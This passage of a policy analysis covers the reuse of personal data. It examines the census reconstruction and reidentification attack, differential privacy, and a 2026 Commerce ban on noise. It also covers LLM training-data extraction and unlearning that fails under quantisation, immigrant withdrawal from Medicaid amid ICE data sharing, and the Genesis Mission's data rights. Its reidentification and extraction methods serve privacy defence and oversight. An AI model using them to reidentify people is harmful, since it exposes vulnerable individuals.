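The researchers used standard optimisation software to solve equations like these for every populated block. A second program calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. In 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the tables. An attacker would therefore know, without seeing any confidential data, that those records matched the bureau's internal file on sex, age group, race and ethnicity.

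They then matched the rebuilt records by block, sex and age to two files of named people, and checked the results against the original census answers. One file combined commercial databases from around 2010. The other came from the census itself, to simulate an attacker with very good information.

| Named file | People in file | Matched to a rebuilt record | Confirmed as correct | Share of matches confirmed |
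|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data | 286.7 million | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41.2% |
| Census data | 276.0 million | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 77.9% |

### The dispute over the match rates

An earlier version of the experiment put the number of identifiable people at 52 million, and the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) still cites that figure. Critics have disputed such totals for two reasons.

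Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. The later calculation showed that only one reconstruction fits for blocks containing 97 million people, so the objection does not apply to them. It still applies in part to the other two-thirds of the population, though no more than about a fifth of records nationwide could differ between reconstructions.

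Other critics pointed out that guessing works about as well as the reconstruction. With the commercial data, someone who assumed that everyone had their block's most common race and ethnicity would have been right about 76.3 million people, more than the reconstruction was. The critics have a good point, because the national totals mostly reflect how similar neighbours are.

Abowd and colleagues reply that confidentiality matters most for people who are unlike their neighbours. They found 3.4 million people who differed from their block's majority in race or ethnicity, were the only person of their sex and age group there, and lived in a block with a single solution. With the census-quality file, the attack assigned a race and ethnicity to 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million, or 95 per cent. Guessing the block's majority race and ethnicity was right 2.5 per cent of the time.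 With the commercial file, the attack correctly identified about 560,000 such people.

That last number is a better guide than 68 million to what a marketing company could have learned only from the census. A government agency with good tax or benefits records might have come closer to 2.3 million. These are also the people an agency would look for if it wanted to find members of a minority. Race is often easy to learn in other ways, but the same method could reveal other details in the tables, such as whether a child is adopted. If the 2030 census asked about legal status and the bureau published detailed tables of the answers, the method could reveal that too.

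No agency is known to have used this method to find people, so the 2010 protections count as never tested on the five-step scale, although the experiment suggests they would have failed.

### Differential privacy

For the 2020 census, the bureau replaced swapping with noise, meaning small random changes to the published counts. It based the system on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the published results can depend on any one person. In its basic form, a method *M* satisfies the limit if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results *S*:

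Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

In differential privacy, epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. At zero, the results are equally likely with or without any one person's data, so they reveal nothing about anyone and are useless as statistics. A higher epsilon means less noise and weaker protection.

Suppose the bureau publishes the number of Asian residents on the made-up block with ε = 0.69, which makes e^ε about 2. It adds nothing to the true count with probability 1/3, adds or subtracts one with probability 1/6 each, adds or subtracts two with probability 1/12 each, and so on. The true count is 1, so the bureau publishes "1" with probability 1/3. Without the younger woman's record, the true count would be 0, and the bureau would publish "1" with probability 1/6. An attacker who thought there was an even chance that her record was in the data would now put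 that chance at two in three. No published number could raise the attacker's estimate above that.

In a city of 100,000 people, an error of one or two hardly matters. But the epsilons of separate tables add up, so ten tables that could each change the odds by a factor of 2 could together change them by a factor of 1,024. The Census Bureau set a total epsilon of 17.14 for people's records in the 2020 redistricting data, using a variant of the formula. At that level the worst-case factor is in the tens of millions, which guarantees very little.

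The case for the 2020 system therefore depends more on tests of actual attacks. When Abowd and colleagues applied its noise to the 2010 data, the attack's accuracy for the most exposed group fell from 95 per cent to about 22 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing in proportion to each block's population. With half of all households swapped instead, the attack was still right more than 75 per cent of the time.

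Noise protects only what the bureau publishes, and the internal file still contains everyone's original answers. The bureau stores names and addresses separately and replaces them with codes, but the researchers used those codes to link named people in commercial databases to their census records. If Congress suspended Title 13 as it suspended the earlier ban in 1942, the bureau could use the same codes to produce a list of names.

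### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department prohibited noise in its statistical products. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes coarsening, such as rounding numbers or combining small areas, the preferred protection and lets the Census Bureau withhold a figure only as a last resort. The bureau interprets the ban as covering both differential privacy and swapping. The census had used swapping since 1990, according to a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog.

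In the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), officials explain that noise had raised concerns about the accuracy and trustworthiness of the statistics. At a conference in Boston on 2 August, they added that it was hard to explain to people who use the data. They gave anecdotes but no systematic evidence, according to Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*

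The concern about accuracy has some merit. A village council with a surprising population figure cannot tell whether residents have moved away or the bureau has added noise. But coarsening the data, like adding noise, affects small places most, and it may leave the village with no separate figure. The bureau never added noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress.

Census Bureau officials conceded in Boston that the bureau could no longer publish some data it had previously released, but accounts differ on how much. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports, based on attendees' notes, that the bureau would withdraw entire data sets. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that it was not discontinuing any data products. The discrepancy may be partly a matter of terminology, since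 a data product can continue with fewer tables.

Small areas and small groups are likely to lose the most detail. Officials said the last redistricting file without noise dated from 1980. It had less information on race than later files, no count of people old enough to vote, and block figures for only some areas. Jarosz and colleagues expect less detail in 2030 too, and they expect the ban to reduce the data in County Business Patterns, which covers local employers.

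The ban has coincided with delays to the American Community Survey. In August the Census Bureau (2026) could not give a release date for the one-year figures because it was still looking for methods that complied with the ban. It published them on 29 October, the survey's first release under the new policy (Census State Data Centers, 2026). In December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the five-year figures in January 2027.

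The ban does not necessarily make people easier to find. The bureau's acting director, George Cook, said Title 13 still prohibits tables that would let someone reconstruct and identify records. County totals alone would reveal very little about the woman on the made-up block. The risk would increase if the bureau removed the noise but kept publishing detailed block tables.

### Secure research environments and access logs

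As public tables become less detailed, more researchers will need the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where approved researchers analyse restricted microdata under supervision. Secure research environments like these keep records on the custodian's system, and staff check results before releasing them. This makes copying harder but does not always prevent it, as the exports from UK Biobank's platform show.

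A receiving agency must get a project approved before it can log in to such a system, and the custodian can refuse a project aimed at finding individuals. But the custodian's administrators can search or export the records, so a lawful order to the custodian can bypass the research rules.

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patients' records, has stricter controls. Researchers write their code using dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and a public log shows what ran. The platform would be a poor way for an official to get one patient's address. But the address would still be in the underlying medical records, and whoever controls those could be ordered to disclose it.

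An access log records who opened which record and when. It can deter a clerk from looking up a neighbour, because a supervisor may ask why. Tampering can be made detectable by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. An outside body needs its own copy of the latest fingerprint, or the custodian could change an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints to hide it.

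A log does not block a search that the law allows. Its value depends on who reads it and whether they can disclose what they find. If an order requires secrecy, the only people who see the search in the log may be those who already know about it.

### Split encryption keys

Splitting an encryption key among several organisations stops any one of them from reading the records alone.

One way to split a key relies on two points determining a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and a computer picks the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives the health office the point (1, 10), a regulator the point (2, 13) and a court the point (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, which is the value of *y* when *x* is zero. One of them alone cannot, because a line through a single point could lead to any key. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point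 reveals nothing about the key.

Under this arrangement, police who compel only the health office get a share they can't use alone. They also have to persuade or compel a second holder, who may object. But a statute or court order can require both to cooperate. The split also fails if one holder deceives the other, as reportedly happened with Luca in Mainz.

Choosing holders in different countries makes an order harder to enforce, though it could also delay a legitimate emergency request. Once the holders have combined their shares, whoever receives the decrypted records can copy them. Some systems avoid this by calculating a total from encrypted pieces without assembling the records, but the holders could still agree, or be ordered, to calculate something else.

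### Deletion

Deleting digital records protects them as well as destroying blood samples does, provided that no copies remain, which is hard to prove. ICE was still finding copies of a Medicaid file months after the government promised to delete them. Encrypting every copy with one key and then destroying the key can make them all unreadable at once, but copies that someone has already decrypted remain readable.

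A court can also prevent deletion. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. The order covered many conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

### What stays in a trained model

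A model can outlast the dataset it was trained on. It may reproduce some of the training records, and it keeps the general abilities it learned from them.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training data word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2, including people's names and contact details. Some came from only one document. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, but not most of the books they tested.

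The results for books probably overstate the risk for a typical record, because famous books appear many times in training data, whereas a patient's file might appear once. A model is also an unreliable substitute for a database, because it can invent a plausible address. But an investigator who only wants leads might accept some errors.

The surest way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the model without it, which can be very expensive. Faster "unlearning" methods adjust the existing model so that it stops producing the unwanted information. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). With methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. The figure rose to 83 per cent after routine compression, which stores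 a model's numbers less precisely, so the methods had hidden much of the information without removing it.

Training with differential privacy limits each record's influence on the model. Google used it for VaultGemma, a small language model released in September 2025, and detected no memorisation in its tests. The protection substantially reduced performance, leaving VaultGemma about as capable as models trained without it five years earlier.

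Neither approach prevents function creep that relies on a model's general abilities. In Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's hypothetical case, the hospital's model could still predict psychiatric disorders from callers' voices after the influence of any one volunteer's data was removed. A custodian could lawfully be ordered to hand over such a model even if it contained no recoverable patient records. Removing the ability would mean deleting every copy of the model.

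### What a lawful order could still reach

| Measure | Effect on outsiders or a receiving agency acting alone | What the custodian could still do under a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or coarser tables | Limits what they can infer about one person | Search the original records |
| Secure research environment | Requires approval and makes copying harder | Search or export the records |
| Access log | Makes searches visible to whoever reads the log | Search, leaving an entry |
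| Split keys | Makes one share useless | Decrypt if enough holders cooperate |
| Deletion of every copy | Leaves nothing to obtain | Keep future records |
| Unlearning | Makes some information harder to extract | Hand over the model or an earlier copy |
| No central collection | Forces them to seek records from individual people | Redesign the system to collect records in future |

Later use of records is impossible only if they were never collected or have been completely deleted. Exposure notification came close to collecting none. Not collecting records, or deleting them completely, also prevents some uses that many people would welcome.

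If a custodian needs to keep identifiable records, the other measures can make a new use slower, more expensive or easier to notice. These effects matter most when an agency wants records in bulk, as ICE did from the IRS, and much less when it wants one person's address and has a valid order for it.

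## Surveys and behaviour: what reuse does to participation

Opponents of reuse often argue that it damages the original system, because people stop taking part when they learn where their data might go. Even officials who care little about privacy may find this persuasive, since a health programme cannot help patients who avoid it. Judge Chhabria blocked the first Medicaid transfers partly because the agencies had not considered this risk.

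Reuse reduces participation only if people hear about it, believe it could harm them or someone close to them, and stay away as a result. Surveys can measure that worry, and enrolment and clinic records can measure how many people stay away, but the records seldom show why.

### What immigrants told KFF

The health research organisation KFF and The New York Times surveyed 1,805 immigrant adults in the United States between late August and October 2025 (KFF, 2025). The transfers of Medicaid data had been in the news since June. The sample included naturalised citizens, and people could answer in any of six languages.

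KFF asked respondents how concerned they were about "health officials, hospitals, or health care providers sharing patients' immigration status" with ICE or the border agency. It also asked what they had avoided because of concerns about their own or a relative's immigration status. KFF classed respondents as likely undocumented if they said they had no citizenship, green card or valid visa.

| Answer | All immigrant adults | Likely undocumented |
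|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or very concerned about sharing | 51% | 78% |
| They or a relative had avoided medical care since January 2025 | 14% | 48% |
| Had avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care in the past year | 12% | 46% |
| Had stopped taking part in such a programme since January 2025 | 11% | 42% |

Worry was much more common than action. The figure for avoiding care also includes avoidance by relatives, and only 7 per cent of respondents said they had avoided it themselves. The likely undocumented group had 151 people, so its percentages could be off by about ten percentage points.

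The survey cannot show how much of this was due to data sharing. Its question did not mention Medicaid, so someone who feared that a hospital receptionist would call ICE could give the same answer as someone worried about a federal database. KFF also has no earlier figure for this question. Its figure for avoiding applications rose from 27 to 46 per cent among likely undocumented immigrants between 2023 and 2025, but immigration arrests increased over the same period.

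Other answers suggest a smaller effect. In both 2023 and 2025, 17 per cent of immigrants named Medicaid as their main health insurance and 15 per cent were uninsured. Among those who had skipped or postponed care in 2025, 63 per cent gave cost or lack of insurance as a reason and 19 per cent gave immigration concerns.

Some people may have withdrawn from Medicaid even though the figure held steady. The survey's margin of error is three points, so it could miss a fall of one or two, and new enrolments could hide some departures. People afraid of drawing attention to themselves may also be less likely to answer a survey.

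### Enrolment in California

California's records offer a better measure of behaviour, because the state's Medicaid programme, Medi-Cal, had opened full coverage to undocumented adults. Ong, Luebeck and colleagues (2026), in *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, followed the adults who had gained coverage this way, most of them undocumented. Their number rose to nearly 1.45 million by mid-2025, then fell by about 70,000 by December. Ong and colleagues divided the fall into three parts:

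- About 33,400 people would have left if the group had followed the same trend as other adults on Medi-Cal.
- Up to 13,700 may have left because ICE arrested them.
- The remaining 22,900 departures had no measured explanation. Ong and colleagues consider them consistent with a chilling effect, in which eligible people stay away out of fear.

The unexplained part is about 1.6 per cent of the group's mid-2025 enrolment, and fear may not account for all of it. Rising wages could have made some people ineligible, and the governor's May 2025 proposal to stop enrolling undocumented adults may have discouraged others from applying or renewing.

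The study also cannot separate fear of data sharing from fear of raids. Monthly ICE arrests in California more than tripled from June 2025, just as news of the Medicaid transfers broke. Among people aged 26 to 49, enrolment fell by 6 per cent for non-Latinos and 5.5 per cent for Latinos, so the cause affected both groups.

The fall then accelerated. KFF Health News' *Medi-Cal Immigrant Enrollment Is Dropping. Researchers Point to Trump’s Policies* reports that enrolment among immigrants without legal status fell by almost 100,000 in the second half of 2025. By March 2026 the drop since June 2025 had reached 244,000, or 15 per cent, according to CHCF's *What Data Tell Us About 730,000 Californians Who Have Left Medi-Cal* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, more than half of the drop came in the first three months of 2026.

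That January, California stopped enrolling new undocumented adults, so nobody replaced those who left. In the same month, KFF reports, a news organisation published the agreement that gave ICE access to Medicaid data. The enrolment freeze could explain much of the faster decline among adults, even if people were no more afraid than before.

Undocumented children provide a better test because the freeze did not apply to them. Their Medi-Cal enrolment fell by 20 per cent, or 44,000, between June 2025 and March 2026. Fear is a likely reason for a fall that large, though some families may have left the state or the country. Renewing coverage also became harder for everyone when pandemic-era rules expired in July 2025. About two-thirds of the people Medi-Cal lost in those nine months were not undocumented.

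A study could better estimate the effect of data sharing by comparing states protected by the Medicaid injunction with the other 28. But the two groups also differ in the coverage they offer immigrants, and few patients are likely to know which court order applies to them.

### Missed appointments and emergency visits

Salhi, Rapaport and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Emergency Department Visits Among Undocumented Patients*, compared the 24 weeks before 21 January 2025 with the 24 weeks after it at five hospitals in a Massachusetts health system. On 20 January, the government had rescinded a policy that limited immigration enforcement in places such as hospitals.

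The hospitals do not record immigration status, so the researchers counted patients who had no recorded insurance or had a type of emergency cover open to undocumented people. Emergency visits by these patients fell by 11.2 per cent among adults and 13.4 per cent among children, while total visits hardly changed. Visits for the most critical conditions did not fall, which may mean people still came when they had no choice.

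Most of this period came before anyone outside government knew about the Medicaid transfers, so data sharing cannot explain most of the decline. The comparison is also between different seasons, autumn and spring, and some patients may have moved away or been deported.

The effect of a large enforcement operation was easier to see in Minneapolis. While about 3,000 federal agents were in the area, missed appointments among Hispanic children were more than 50 per cent higher than in the same weeks of the two previous winters, according to Stateline's *Immigration activity is taking a toll on children's health, doctors say* (2026). CMS sent ICE the records of Minnesota refugees during those weeks, but the families could not have known that.

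Some people avoided care even when government policy was not to use Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. Seitz and Martin, in *As Trump’s raids ramp up, a Texas region’s residents stay inside*, cite a study of three cities in which check-ups for children of immigrant mothers fell by 5 per cent after the 2016 election. Such a policy may not reassure people who fear arrest on the way to the clinic.

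Families may also worry about the public charge rule, under which officials can refuse a green card to someone they expect to depend on public benefits. *The role of nonfinancial factors*, which explains how the Congressional Budget Office forecasts insurance coverage, cites a survey of adults in immigrant families with children. In that survey, 9.6 per cent said that they or a relative had avoided Medicaid or the related children's programme for fear of being refused a green card later.

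These fears can be hard to separate even in a single family. A North Carolina paediatrician told Stateline about a boy, a US citizen on Medicaid, whose parents had stopped refilling his ADHD prescription. They feared that Medicaid paperwork would make them a target, and they did not want officials to label them as users of public resources. The first worry was about data sharing, while the second sounds more like a worry about the public charge rule.

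### Census confidentiality and response

Researchers can compare what people say with what they do more directly in the US census, because the Census Bureau knows who returned a form. Eleanor Singer, a survey researcher at the University of Michigan, studied privacy concerns and census participation over several censuses. In *The impact of privacy and confidentiality concerns on survey participants*, Singer, Mathiowetz and Couper (1993) found that people who had these concerns were less likely to mail back their 1990 forms, after allowing for demographic differences. The effect was "not very large" and differed between black and white respondents.

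*Final Report on the 1999-2000 Surveys of Privacy Attitudes* (Singer, Van Hoewyk and colleagues, 2001) reports on telephone surveys of 3,655 people for the 2000 census. About half answered in summer and autumn 1999, and the rest between April and July 2000, after the census forms had gone out. The Census Bureau then matched about 60 per cent of the respondents to its records of returned forms.

In the 2000 survey, people who believed that law-enforcement agencies might misuse the census were less likely to have returned the form. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing fear of function creep. But some respondents may have ignored the form first and cited this belief afterwards to justify it. The 1999 survey avoids that problem because people answered it before the census. In their answers, the same belief did not reliably predict who returned the form, though their opinions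 may have changed in the months between the survey and the census.

Singer and colleagues concluded that attitudes to privacy explained only a small part of the difference between people who returned the census form and people who didn't. They thought their figures probably understated the effect, because people who saw the census as an invasion of privacy were harder to match.

Many people took part in the census without knowing how the law protected their answers. In 2000 only about 17 per cent of respondents knew that other agencies could not get census answers with names attached, but about 86 per cent of the respondents whose records the bureau could match had mailed back their forms. A publicity campaign around the census seems to have improved knowledge of the confidentiality law, but it did not increase the share of people who trusted the bureau to obey it.

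The Census Bureau also ran an experiment during the 2000 census, which gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey. It sent different versions of the official form and cover letter to ten groups of households. Some versions included an optional request for Social Security numbers, and some explained that the bureau might use records from other federal agencies.

Asking for the Social Security number of everyone in the household reduced mail response by 2.1 per cent in areas that the census usually covers well and by 2.7 per cent in areas it covers badly, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Results From the Social Security Number, Privacy Attitudes, and Notification Experiment* (2004). The difference between the two areas was not statistically significant. Telling households about the use of other agencies' records also lowered response, but there was no clear further drop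 when the form already asked for Social Security numbers.

In the telephone surveys, only 55 per cent of people had said they would be willing to give their number, so the request bothered far more people than it stopped from taking part. Some of those it bothered took part but withheld some answers, since forms that asked for everyone's number came back with more missing answers.

The experiment tested the effect of the Census Bureau receiving data, but not of it sharing data with the police. A letter warning that immigration officers could read the answers might have had a much larger effect, especially on households with an undocumented member. The focus groups on a citizenship question before the 2020 census cannot show how many people would have refused to answer.

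### Who withdraws, and for how long

An average can hide a large effect on a small group. A 2 per cent fall in census response would hardly matter nationally if evenly spread, but could seriously distort the count of a neighbourhood where most of the missing households lived. The KFF survey and the Medi-Cal figures both show the largest withdrawals among undocumented immigrants and their children, though data sharing is only one possible cause.

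People whom the new use does not target also withdraw. Likely undocumented immigrants made up 10 per cent of KFF's sample. If 42 per cent of them had stopped using a benefit programme, they accounted for about four of the 11 percentage points reported for all immigrants. More than half of those who had stopped were therefore probably citizens or legal residents. This matters for the argument from lost trust, because a government may not mind if undocumented people leave a programme, but it is harder to defend a policy that also drives away people the programme is supposed to serve.

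There is less evidence on how long these effects last. The Minneapolis doctors were still seeing frightened families months after the operation there ended. Ong and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that some Latino and Asian immigrants avoided Medi-Cal even after the federal government reversed changes to the public charge rule. Restoring an old promise may therefore not bring everyone back quickly. No published figures yet show whether people return to Medicaid after a court limits data sharing.

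Restoring protection may also have little effect if people do not notice it. *State sanctuary policies and the immigration enforcement activities across US counties* examined state laws that limit cooperation with immigration authorities. It found no statistically significant change in enrolment in Medicaid or food aid between 2011 and 2023, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. In counties with high enforcement, the estimated change in Medicaid enrolment ranged from a fall of about 15 per cent to a rise of 94 per cent.

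Whether people withdraw also depends on the consequences for them. American law requires people to answer the census. Singapore's government had linked the easing of pandemic restrictions to the number of people using TraceTogether, so someone who lost trust in January 2021 still had a reason to keep the app. When England planned a central collection of family doctors' records that year, patients could opt out and still see their doctor. Opt-outs of that kind measure objection to reuse but not any loss of care.

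Stable participation is weak evidence that people accept a new use, since a patient who needs dialysis may stay enrolled however frightened they are. If people can't leave, a custodian that opposes reuse only because they might leave has no argument. It would have to rely on the promise it made when it collected the data, or on the harm the new use could do to people who stayed.

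## Shared national AI platforms: what their own documents allow

A shared national AI platform gives many institutions access to publicly funded computers, datasets and AI models through one system. A team usually needs an allocation, which is a grant of computing time to a named project for a stated use. The datasets come from custodians who made different promises when they collected the data, so a use that fits the platform's purpose can still break a promise made about a particular dataset.

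### The purpose of the Genesis Mission

President Trump started the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the Department of Energy to build the American Science and Security Platform, which combines federal supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI models and automated laboratories. The department oversees 17 national laboratories and includes the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

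The order lists stronger national security among the mission's aims, along with faster scientific discovery and "energy dominance". Military use of the platform is not function creep in itself, because the government announced the national security aim at the start.

The order required the department to plan how to bring in data from federally funded research, other agencies, universities and approved companies. Many of these datasets were collected before the mission began. If a university collected lung scans to study asthma, the patients agreed to asthma research, and the order did not change that.

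The order requires the platform to respect existing law, including privacy, classification and intellectual property protections. But HIPAA binds hospitals and insurers, so it might no longer protect a record once a hospital has lawfully passed it to the platform. The order adds no limits on what the data can be used for. It requires "uniform and stringent" data access rules for collaborators outside the federal government but not for federal agencies, though it requires careful vetting of all users.

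The Energy Secretary must report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, users, scientific results and partnerships. The report does not have to cover requests to reuse data or refusals of them, and the order does not require the report to be published. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The secretary reviews the list of scientific challenges every year in consultation with the White House, so the platform can take on new kinds of work without a vote in Congress.

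### Civilian and nuclear-security data

The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet *Genesis Mission Data Team* describes a single team that prepares data from both the civilian laboratories and the NNSA. According to the department's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, experts from all 17 laboratories are also building a computing system that can work in open, restricted and classified environments.

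Information does not flow equally in both directions between these environments. *Data as an Operational Enabler* (King, 2026) contrasts the department's open science data, which it shares publicly where possible, with NNSA data, which only cleared collaborators may see. These rules keep weapons data from civilian researchers but were not written to keep civilian data from weapons researchers. That could matter for a restricted medical dataset, though hardly for a public table of melting points.

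The platform's design offers some protection. Grisham (2026), in *DOE Data Days 2026*, explains that each laboratory or programme will keep control of access to its own data and join the platform through a "data contract". A custodian that controls access can refuse a request, as the Census Bureau refused the FBI in the 1930s, but would lose that power if the data moved to a single central store.

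But Grisham, who helps lead the data team, listed data-use agreements, including those between the laboratories, among the mission's remaining major challenges. Another was the "mosaic effect", in which combined datasets reveal something that none of them reveals alone. For example, a building's electricity use and a list of equipment deliveries might show when a sensitive experiment took place. Separate access decisions do not prevent this if each custodian looks only at its own dataset.

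The platform could also produce a new kind of record. Grisham's slides propose storing the AI agents' reasoning and responses, the context people gave them, and data on how the system ran, in order to improve later reasoning and models. These records could reveal what a university team was investigating long before it published, so they would need their own limits on use.

### Who has joined

By summer 2026 more than 15 agencies were taking part in the Genesis Mission, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The newer members include the Defense Department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the research arm of Homeland Security. The number of scientific challenges rose from 26 to 33, with additions in biomedical research and national security.

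The Medicaid transfers were between HHS and Homeland Security, but the two departments' stated work on Genesis is quite different from those transfers. Homeland Security joined to make software and critical infrastructure more secure. There is no sign that HHS has contributed Medicaid records or that immigration officers have access.

The American Science Cloud is the part of the platform through which outside teams get models, data and computing. GovCIO Media reports that the first funding round gave 342 organisations access to it. Scientific Computing World's *US energy department unveils first wave of Genesis Mission AI research projects* breaks the total down into 16 national laboratories, 142 universities, 157 companies, 13 non-profits and 14 other bodies, which share 278 awards. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*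 (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects by October.

The 342 organisations take part in awards, but some may not use the cloud yet. American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits access to first-phase award teams that are also approved to use the cloud's gateway to AI models. The Department of Energy separately lists dozens of partner organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Palantir, but being listed does not show that a company can see any particular dataset.

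### Permission to use the platform and permission to use data

A team first wins an award, then applies for accounts and requests a project on the cloud. American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* describes a project as a container for users and resources "within an approved scope". The department therefore has a clear check on each project at the start, after which the lead researcher or a deputy decides who may join.

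Under Department of Energy guidance, access to a model or an AI agent does not by itself authorise anyone to use a dataset. The guidance requires teams to confirm which data they may use before they enter their first prompt. This rule is sensible because an agent connected to several datasets could otherwise combine them without permission.

However, the Department of Energy's *Data Management and Sharing Guidance* warns that the rules governing access and permitted purposes can change during a dataset's life. It does not specify who has to agree to a change or whether anyone must tell the contributor. Some flexibility is necessary, since a team may want to keep its data private until publication and then open the data to everyone. But the same wording would also cover a change from medical research to security work.

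Data cards could help later users respect the original terms. Each dataset is supposed to have one, a short description that both people and software can read. In a presentation on the cards, McSpadden (2026) lists access restrictions as a required detail, but the policy behind them and the approved computing environments as optional. A later user might therefore learn that a dataset is restricted without learning what its contributors had agreed to.

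### What the contracts give the government

The contracts reveal more than the order about how the government may use data. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) are templates for the agreements that award winners sign. They define "Unlimited Rights" as the government's right to use and share data "in any manner and for any purpose". "Government" means every federal agency and department, so these rights extend beyond the Energy Department.

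Some data receive more protection. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), which passes the Genesis terms on to a national laboratory and its subcontractors, contains the two notices that a contributor can attach to data. The notices restrict disclosure outside the government but not use within it.

| Data delivered to the government | Disclosure outside the government | Use by other federal agencies |
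|---|---|---|
| Data from open research projects, and other data without a valid notice | No limit | No limit |
| New datasets and model data marked as protected | Barred for up to five years in most cases, except to contractors and evaluators | No limit in the notice |
| Confidential business data that existed before the project | Needs the owner's written permission, except for some contractors and evaluators | No limit in the notice |

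These clauses determine who owns the data and who may copy it, but they do not override privacy law. A Certificate of Confidentiality that protects a study's records, for example, still applies. Where no statute limits reuse, the standard contract does not limit it either. The template leaves a blank for specific rights in curated data, so a university could negotiate narrower rights.

The strongest protection for individuals is a ban on delivering personal information to the department unless the project's technical objectives allow it, since a receiving agency cannot get a name that was never put on the platform. The template for data-use agreements also bars partners from exchanging personal or health information without written authorisation. Partners must remove identifying details from any such data they use for training, assess the risk of re-identification, and test whether the model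 has memorised records.

The ban does less to control derived models. Under the contracts, a project may have to deliver a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A project could therefore put a model like the voice-analysis one in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's hospital example on the platform without uploading any personal information, and another agency could use it.

The "Prohibited Uses" row of the data-use template requires partners to use the project's models and data only "in accordance with applicable laws, regulation, and U.S. national security requirements". This is similar to the "all lawful uses" clause that the Defense Department wanted from Anthropic, and it has the same weakness. Other rows address dangerous abilities rather than the reuse of data, requiring safety tests before anyone releases a model that could help design a pathogen or attack infrastructure.

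The contracts do set purpose limits on things the drafters wanted to protect. A partner that brings its own earlier model or dataset licenses it to the others "solely" for work under the agreement, and can revoke the licence. The limits on foreign access are stricter. For two years after a project ends, the award winner needs written approval before giving a foreign-controlled organisation access to non-public data, and any transfer that breaks this rule is void. Lawyers could write a similar clause to keep a health dataset from being used for policing or weapons research.

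The department, its inspector general and Congress's audit office can all examine an award winner's records. The data-use template also requires partners to log access and keep a history of each dataset. These audits would help catch a company that misused data. If another federal agency reused the data, it would not be breaking the award winner's contract, so the auditors would have nothing to enforce under these clauses. The inspector general could still investigate the department under general powers.

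Research can also move out of the open environment after it has begun. The agreements are meant for unclassified work that researchers can publish, but the department may review the results at any time. If it decides that some are classified, the team must hand them over. This is reasonable, since a civilian project could accidentally discover a way to make nuclear material. The people who contributed the data would probably never know that their work had become secret.

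### The case for broad rights

The government has good reasons to want broad rights. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, describes the cloud as a shared environment for researchers who would otherwise build separate AI systems. Data can also be useful well outside the project that produced them. At Savannah River National Laboratory, researchers are using AI to understand the gases released by turning nuclear waste into glass, work that could make the process cheaper. If every reuse needed a new agreement, a second team might repeat an expensive experiment instead of looking up the result.

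This argument is strong for measurements of gases and metals, which make up much of the department's data, but weaker for biomedical data, because the people who supplied it accepted a more limited purpose and may not know the platform exists. The contracts apply the same rights to both kinds of data. LawAI sees the order as a chance to modernise oversight of research that could be misused, especially in fields such as biotechnology, but that oversight would not necessarily cover the reuse of patients' data.

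No public record shows an agency asking to use a Genesis dataset for a purpose its contributor had not agreed to, so the platform's safeguards count as untested.

### The National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started the pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give academics and small companies access to computing, data and models they could not afford. Its main track supports open research. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead a secure track for sensitive data, such as medical records.

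The Defense Department and its research agency DARPA were among the pilot's first partners, so their involvement is not a later change of purpose. The pilot seems to have no general ban on research with military uses, though work that a team must keep secret would not suit the open track. The pilot is based on executive policy, and members of Congress have proposed the CREATE AI Act to put the resource into law. A statute could fix the resource's purposes more firmly, but only if it also covered the reuse of contributed data.

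### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government and its research funding agency, UKRI, distribute computing time through calls for proposals, each with its own conditions. No rule excluding defence research seems to apply to all the calls.

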